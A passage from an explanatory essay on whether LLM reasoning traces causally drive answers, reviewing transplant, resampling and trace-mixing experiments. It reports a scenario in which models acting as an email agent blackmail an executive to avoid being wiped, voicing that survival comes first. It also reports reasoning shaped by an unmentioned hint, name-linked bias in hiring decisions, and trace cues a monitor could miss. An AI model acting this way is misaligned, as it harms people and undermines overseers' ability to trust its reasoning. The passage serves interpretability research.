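With traces from the Qwen model, for instance, all seven readers scored 64.4 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace determines a reader's top answer, while the reader's own tendencies determine how it spreads probability over the other options.

The 83 percent is based on token probabilities after a single trace, which are p(a|q,c) in the notation of the first section, so it isn't evidence that the answer distribution, p(a|q), is settled before the reasoning. Suppose a model's trace firmly concludes A in 70 percent of runs and B in the other 30 percent. After any one trace, nearly all the probability is on one answer. The 70/30 split exists only across traces, so an experiment with one trace per question can't detect it.

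The percentages are also shares of a small amount of variation. Across the 49 MNLI pairings, final accuracy ranged only from 60.9 to 69.4 percent and the divergence from 0.070 to 0.086. The analysis identifies what accounts for the differences between these averages, but it doesn't measure how much the trace contributed to any one answer.

Chen and colleagues also cut each trace into ten segments and repeated the analysis after each one. On MNLI, the source of the trace explained 4.3 percent of the variance in accuracy after five segments, 38.3 percent after eight, 65.2 percent after nine and 99.5 percent after the last. They link the late jump to the explicit conclusion that usually ends a trace. If that's right, the 99.5 percent may mostly measure how reliably one model repeats an answer that another has already stated.

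### Copying a stated answer

A model that copies the answer at the end of a trace looks as though it depends on the reasoning. Changing the trace changes the answer, and damaging the trace lowers accuracy, even if the model doesn't use the intermediate steps.

In one test in *The Last Word Often Wins*, Qwen 2.5-3B read worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and gave the answers. When the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, errors planted in the last third cut the model's accuracy from 97 to 21 percent. With that line removed, errors in the same place cut accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, which suggests that most of the first drop came from the stated answer rather than the final reasoning steps.

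A second test used each combination of correct or faulty reasoning steps and a right or wrong final line. Accuracy was 95 percent when faulty steps ended in the right answer and 40 percent when correct steps ended in a wrong one. The next table shows how often different models followed a wrong final line after correct steps.

| Model | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% |
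| Mistral-7B | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% |

Copying could still explain Chen's result, even though six of the seven models have at least 30 billion parameters. In the other test, a strong model can detect that a trace's final line contradicts its correct arithmetic. Chen's questions had no firm answer, and the traces' conclusions presumably agreed with their own arguments, so a model had little basis for rejecting them.

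A model that copies conclusions from the reasoning it reads can also do real reasoning when it writes. In the same study's forced-answer test, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 1.5 percent with the question alone to 27 percent after three steps and 56 percent after the full solution. Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 49 percent. The models evidently get their right answers by writing the steps, but a small model tends to repeat a conclusion that has already been written without checking it.

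So anyone who moves a trace from one run or model to another should first delete the sentences that state an answer. The remaining text is still useful. Qwen 2.5-3B got 58 percent of the problems right when given solutions without the final line, compared with 6 percent when given the question alone.

### Content that comes back

Deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace has little effect if the model soon writes it again. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where a model working as a company's email agent reads that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. When the content of a removed sentence reappeared, they resampled from that point, and they counted the rounds until it stopped reappearing.

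Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Keeping them out changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which on a 70/30 split would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Keeping out sentences that formed a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had a larger effect. All the kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important before the researchers accounted for content that came back after it was removed.

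The content's return doesn't favour any of the three accounts. If the model has settled on blackmail, it will keep returning to text that supports blackmail. If only the odds are settled, or if the reasoning settles the choice, the content returns because the emails make it likely. The accounts differ on what happens when the content doesn't return. If the answer is settled, the model should reach blackmail by another route. If the reasoning doesn't affect the odds, the rate of blackmail should stay the same. If the content matters, we'd expect a lasting change in the rate.

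By that standard, the remarks about self-preservation seem to have little effect on the outcome. The result for plans is less clear than it seems, because a plan to blackmail someone is very nearly the final answer. Preventing the model from writing one would make other outcomes more likely even if no argument had any influence. Macar and colleagues also report a larger effect for sentences that identify the affair as leverage. That is better evidence for the reasoning account, since such a sentence gives a reason to act without stating a decision to do so.

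### Why handwritten edits understate effects

Many studies test a reasoning step by replacing it with a handwritten one. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into traces from the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other traces had effects close to zero. The researchers also had the model generate candidate sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

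A handwritten sentence often doesn't fit the text around it, and the model may ignore it. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions and 11.4 percent of resampled ones. In one example, the model noted that only the executive could start the wipe, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on discussing the executive's keycard. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

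Resampled sentences could err in the other direction, because a sentence of doubt that the model writes itself may also name a specific alternative and so add more than doubt to the trace. A model's own continuations still average out to its current odds. Selecting the sentences that make blackmail less likely therefore shows where runs diverge, but not that reasoning as a whole changes the odds set by the prompt.

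### Traces written under a hint

That rule doesn't apply to text from a different prompt, so the next experiment in *Thought Branches* is more useful here. Macar and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on the 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint had worked. The hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it after each sentence, placed the opening part after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

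The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence deciding the outcome. The transplanted text therefore carried the hint's influence into runs whose prompt had never contained the hint. The hint also changed how the model reasoned, since the word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint present. They call this nudged reasoning, meaning a real but biased process rather than a justification for an answer the model already had.

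The probability of the hinted answer would rise over the trace on any account, because the traces were selected for ending in that answer. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rise, and would be a good control. The gradualness of the rise is more informative, because an arbitrary early draw should produce a jump near the beginning, and a slip should produce one wherever the mistake occurs. Many small steps fit a trace in which considerations accumulate.

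### Reasons for and against a candidate

Of these cases, the résumé prompts from the first section are closest to a 70/30 split. For each version of a résumé, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces and sampled one continuation from each sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, then calculated the average change in the rate of "yes" after a sentence from each cluster.

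Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured "no". Mentions of skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often counted against the candidate too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already made that answer nearly certain. The sentences that changed the odds gave recognisable reasons, which would be unexpected if the trace were just a complicated way of picking an answer at random.

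The prompts also varied the candidate's name to suggest different ethnicities and genders. Sentences whose frequency differed between names suggesting a Black woman and a White man tended to be ones that affected the decision, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a regression, the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision, and this mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

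The prompt may set the odds of each reason, and the reasons may then determine the answer, but the regression can't exclude the reverse. If the name had already inclined the model towards "no", the model might write "overqualified" to justify it, and the sentence would still statistically account for the decision. The resampled effects are better evidence because they measure the odds just before and just after a sentence, but they too describe continuations the model was already likely to write. A direct test of whether the reasons determine the answer would prevent any mention of overqualification in several hundred runs and see whether the overall rate of "yes" rises. It would also compare that rate with the rate when the model answers the same prompts immediately.

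### Swapping text between an A run and a B run

Suppose one run of a prompt ends in answer A and another ends in B. Giving the first run the second run's trace can't distinguish the accounts, because both runs began from the same prompt state. Once the B trace follows the prompt, nothing remains of the A run, so the experiment just repeats the B run up to its answer.

A useful swap has to mix the two traces. An experimenter could split each trace into its opening and the considerations that follow, delete every sentence that states an answer, and sample a few hundred continuations from each mixture. The table shows which answer should dominate, assuming that under the settled-distribution account the model draws its answer in the opening.

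| Text placed after the prompt | Settled answer A | Only the odds settled | Settled by the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole B trace | B | B | B |
| B's opening, A's considerations | A | B | A |
| A's opening, B's considerations | A, unless they include the slip | A | B |

If the draw instead comes at the conclusion, the deletions remove it. On the settled-distribution account, both mixtures should then return to about 70/30, because neither set of considerations influences the answer.

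The exception in the last row matters most on maths problems, where B's considerations may contain the mistake that made the run slip. Correcting that mistake should bring back A on the settled-answer account and might also do so on the reasoning account, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart on these problems. The résumé prompts suit the test better, because one trace can stress experience and another overqualification without either containing an error.

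Mixed traces, like handwritten edits, may contain considerations that don't fit the opening they follow. The model may then ignore them, which would look like evidence that reasoning doesn't matter. Combining the opening of one A run with the considerations of another A run would show how much joining traces affects the answer by itself. It would be even better to sample from B's opening until the model itself produces considerations like those in the A run.

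Finally, the experimenter could give the same mixtures to a different model, as Chen and colleagues did with complete traces. If B's considerations move both models towards B, the written reasons are probably enough to explain the change. If they move only the model that wrote them, the text may be acting as a cue specific to that model, which a monitor reading the trace could easily miss.
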